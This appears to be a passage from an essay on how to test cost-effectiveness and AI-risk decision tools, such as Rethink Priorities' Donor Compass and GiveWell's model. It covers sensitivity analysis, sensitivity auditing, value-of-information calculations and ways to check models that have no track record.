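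Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues write in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020) that varying all of a model's inputs and assumptions together often reveals far more uncertainty than the modellers had admitted. When three of them did this for forecasts of how much land farmers will irrigate, the estimates varied more than fivefold. They also criticise the forecast that Covid-19 would kill 510,000 people in the UK if nobody acted. The modellers had varied only one input, and that alone gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000.

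Charity evaluators have been slow to publish such tests. GiveWell typically doesn't publish analyses of how sensitive its results are to particular inputs, according to its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Froolow, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a pharmaceutical company, rebuilt GiveWell's 2022 model and varied its inputs at the same time. Any of the top charities in the analysis except GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, could have been the most cost-effective. Froolow guessed the input ranges to demonstrate the method, so the result doesn't show how uncertain GiveWell's rankings are.

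### Changing the structure

The third test replaces a formula or decision rule with another that a reasonable builder might have chosen. This is harder because the tool's settings often don't include the alternative, so somebody has to write it.

Donor Compass's advanced mode does let users change two such choices, the risk profile and the aggregation method. In the walkthrough, changing either one redirected most or all of a $10 million budget. The launch version had eight risk profiles and nine aggregation methods, which makes 72 combinations. A donor who is unsure about both choices would learn more from a table showing where the money goes under each combination than from a single allocation. The share of combinations that favour a fund wouldn't be the probability that the fund is best, though, because some of the methods are nearly the same.

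Researchers in political science have found a similar dependence on structure. The Loop's *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science* reports that when researchers varied equally defensible modelling choices on well-studied topics, the same factor often had a statistically significant positive effect in many versions of the model and a significant negative effect in many others. Those researchers had data to fit their models to, but a builder modelling AI catastrophe mostly does not.

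An analyst can also treat a structural choice as an uncertain input and include it in the second test. This suits factual questions, such as whether extinction risk will fall after this century. When the choice reflects values, such as whether to use a cautious or a risk-neutral rule, it is better to show the results for each option separately.

### What Rethink Priorities has published

When it launched Donor Compass in May 2026, Rethink Priorities told a commenter that it would soon release a detailed sensitivity analysis. In its FAQ, it describes the analysis as in preparation, tells readers to "check back soon", and lists sensitivity analyses among its protections against overconfidence. The team may well have run some internally, but donors can't use the results until they are published.

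The work may be harder for this model because a Sobol index needs a range for every input and, according to the same answers, most of the model's inputs are single figures. The team plans to replace these with probability distributions.

It has published some conclusions without the numbers behind them. It considers beliefs about animals' moral weight, attitudes to risk and cluelessness about the far future at least as important to the allocation as cost-effectiveness. It also warns that small changes in the moral weight given to invertebrates can substantially change how much goes to animal welfare. Donors can learn from these statements which settings to try first, but not how far to move them before the advice changes.

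### Asking who framed the question

All three tests start from an existing model. Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing in 2012 to examine the choices made before a model is built, including who commissioned it and whom they consulted. The audit has seven rules, which apply to AI-risk tools roughly as follows.

| Rule | Question about the tool |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use of the model | Does the mathematics clarify the choice or make it harder to challenge? |
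| Hunt for assumptions | What did the builder leave out? |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Did the builder understate the uncertainty in the inputs? |
| Find sensitive assumptions before they find you | Did the builder test the advice before publishing it? |
| Aim for transparency | Can outsiders rerun the model? |
| Do the right sums | Does the model answer the question the user has? |
| Explore all the assumptions together | Did the analyst vary everything at once? |

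*Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) notes that not all the rules apply to every model. In its version, the third rule is to check whether somebody has played down the uncertainty for a purpose. A builder who narrowed the range for r to make P(doom) look decisive would fail that check, even if every calculation was correct.

Saltelli and colleagues describe an audit of a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year, compared with a national total of 110. The government had asked its public health institute what the number would be if the link between power lines and leukaemia was causal. Auditors found 35 assumptions behind the answer. Workshop participants, including experts from the institute, ranked the assumptions by their likely influence on the result and judged how well evidence supported each one. The most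 influential assumptions tended to have the weakest support. The most troublesome were already built into figures the institute had borrowed from other fields.

Someone auditing an AI-risk tool should examine the numbers it takes from other sources as closely as its own formulas. For example, a builder who takes P(doom) from a survey also adopts the survey's definition of catastrophe and its choice of respondents.

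An audit can also uncover objections that no change of input would reveal. For example, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model ignores consent, which the model has no variable for. In 2020, Saltelli and colleagues made a related point about the value of a statistical life, which Jones's spending model uses. They accept that it might help in choosing a health policy, but warn that it can make political decisions look like technical ones.

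The weakness of auditing is that a critic can always name something else that a model leaves out, and could use the seven rules to dismiss any model whose advice they dislike. Ranking the assumptions, as the Dutch workshop did, makes an audit more useful because the builder learns which to investigate first.

### Paying to find out

Once a test has found an uncertainty that matters, the user can act anyway or try to reduce the uncertainty first. The value of information is how much the user can expect a decision to improve if they learn something before making it.

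Suppose the risk is 10%, the loss is 1,000 and the action costs 10. The action is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or none of it. If it works, it prevents an expected loss of 20.

- Acting now: 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0
- Learning first, then acting only if the action works: 0.5 × (20 − 10) + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Research that settles whether the action works is therefore worth 5 units to the user, assuming the answer arrives before the catastrophe could. Research that gives the right answer only 80% of the time is worth less. A favourable result then raises the chance that the action works to 80%, which makes acting worth 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6. A favourable result comes up half the time, so the research is worth 3. At 60% reliability, it is worth 1.

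P(doom) affects the value of the research only between 5% and 10%. At a risk of 5% or less, the action isn't worth taking even if it works, so the research is worth nothing. Its value rises to 5 units at a risk of 10% and stays there at higher risks. A user who is sure that the risk is between 20% and 60% should act in any case, so research to narrow that range would be worthless, even though P(doom) might explain most of the variation in the output. A high Sobol index alone is therefore a poor reason to pay for research.

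Health economists use such calculations to decide whether another trial is worthwhile. Froolow cites a later analysis of streptokinase, a treatment for heart attacks. It found that doctors could have adopted the drug five years earlier, without several large and expensive trials, because more evidence would have been worth so little. In the GiveWell exercise, Froolow estimated that repeating an influential deworming trial would be worth about $500,000, again using guessed ranges.

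Vasco Grilo, a commenter, wanted Donor Compass to recommend research. He couldn't endorse any of the quiz's four positions on animals and thought reducing the uncertainty should take priority over acting on a best guess. Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, replied that the model didn't yet cover such research, but that the team considered it important and might include it later.

The shrimp example from the previous section shows how much this omission could matter. In it, a donor chooses between GiveWell, which scores 20,024 per $1 million, and a project that helps a billion shrimp for the same money. Suppose the donor thinks two weights for a shrimp are equally likely to be right, and research could establish which one is.

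| Possible weights of a shrimp, compared with a human | Best score without research | Expected score with research | Most to spend on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% or 0.1% | 500,500 (shrimp) | 510,012 | 1.9% of the budget |
| 0 or 0.004% | 20,024 (GiveWell) | 30,012 | 33% of the budget |

In the first row, the shrimp project is so much better under the higher weight that the donor loses little by choosing it without research. In the second row, the two options are almost equally good, and research is worth a third of the budget. The size of the budget also matters. Even 1.9% is about $3.7 million for a $200 million fund, but only $19,000 for someone giving $1 million, which wouldn't pay for much research on animal minds.

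The case for Grilo's request is therefore strongest for large donors who are close to a switching point. Splitting the budget between worldviews can hide such cases, because the donor sees a compromise that looks sensible and no sign that funding research might be better. Grilo suggested letting users spread their credence over the four answers, which would give the tool the inputs to estimate the value of research. Another commenter preferred to keep the questions simple. Research is also worth nothing to a donor if it can't change their mind, and it isn't clear that any study could settle a shrimp's moral weight.

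### Advice without a track record

None of these tests can show that a tool's advice is right. Saltelli and colleagues cite weather models as an example of modelling that serves society well, because forecasters have checked them against reality millions of times. Advice about a catastrophe that can happen only once will never have such a record. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it in time.

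Even advice about ordinary charity is hard to test. GiveWell says that testing its adjustments would require the true values of its inputs, which it typically doesn't observe.

When a tool's advice has no track record, forecasts of earlier events can partly substitute for one. Suppose a pessimistic model of AI risk gives a 60% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030, and an optimistic model gives 20%. Someone who trusts the models equally should raise their credence in the pessimistic one to 75% if the sign appears and lower it to 33% if it doesn't. If both models had given 60%, the result would be no reason to favor either. Builders should therefore publish forecasts that differ from those of other models, and choose events that depend on the same beliefs as the advice, because accurate forecasts of release dates, for example, are weak evidence about whether safety research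 works.

Comparing separately built models is another substitute. It can catch arithmetic mistakes, such as mismatched units, as well as differences in judgment. Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence if their builders shared data or advisers. Averaging two models halves the variance of the error if their errors are independent, but cuts it by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. Rebuilding a published model, as Froolow did, can find errors in its calculations but won't reveal much about assumptions that both versions share.

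Builders can also publish every version of a model, along with the errors they find. Rethink Priorities keeps a public log of changes and mistakes for its cross-cause model. After Grilo questioned another estimate, Duffy accepted that the model may have overstated how much good additional money for GiveWell would do, because the team had used the average value of the 2025 grants. Duffy promised more research before the fund made further grants and said any changes would appear on the website. But Duffy declined to guess how a correction would change the recommended allocation, because its effect across the worldviews wasn't predictable.

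If the log records the allocation before and after each correction, readers can see how much correcting a real error changes the advice. They can also see whether the corrections tend to favour the same cause. That would be evidence of bias in the original judgments, which readers could not detect from any single version.
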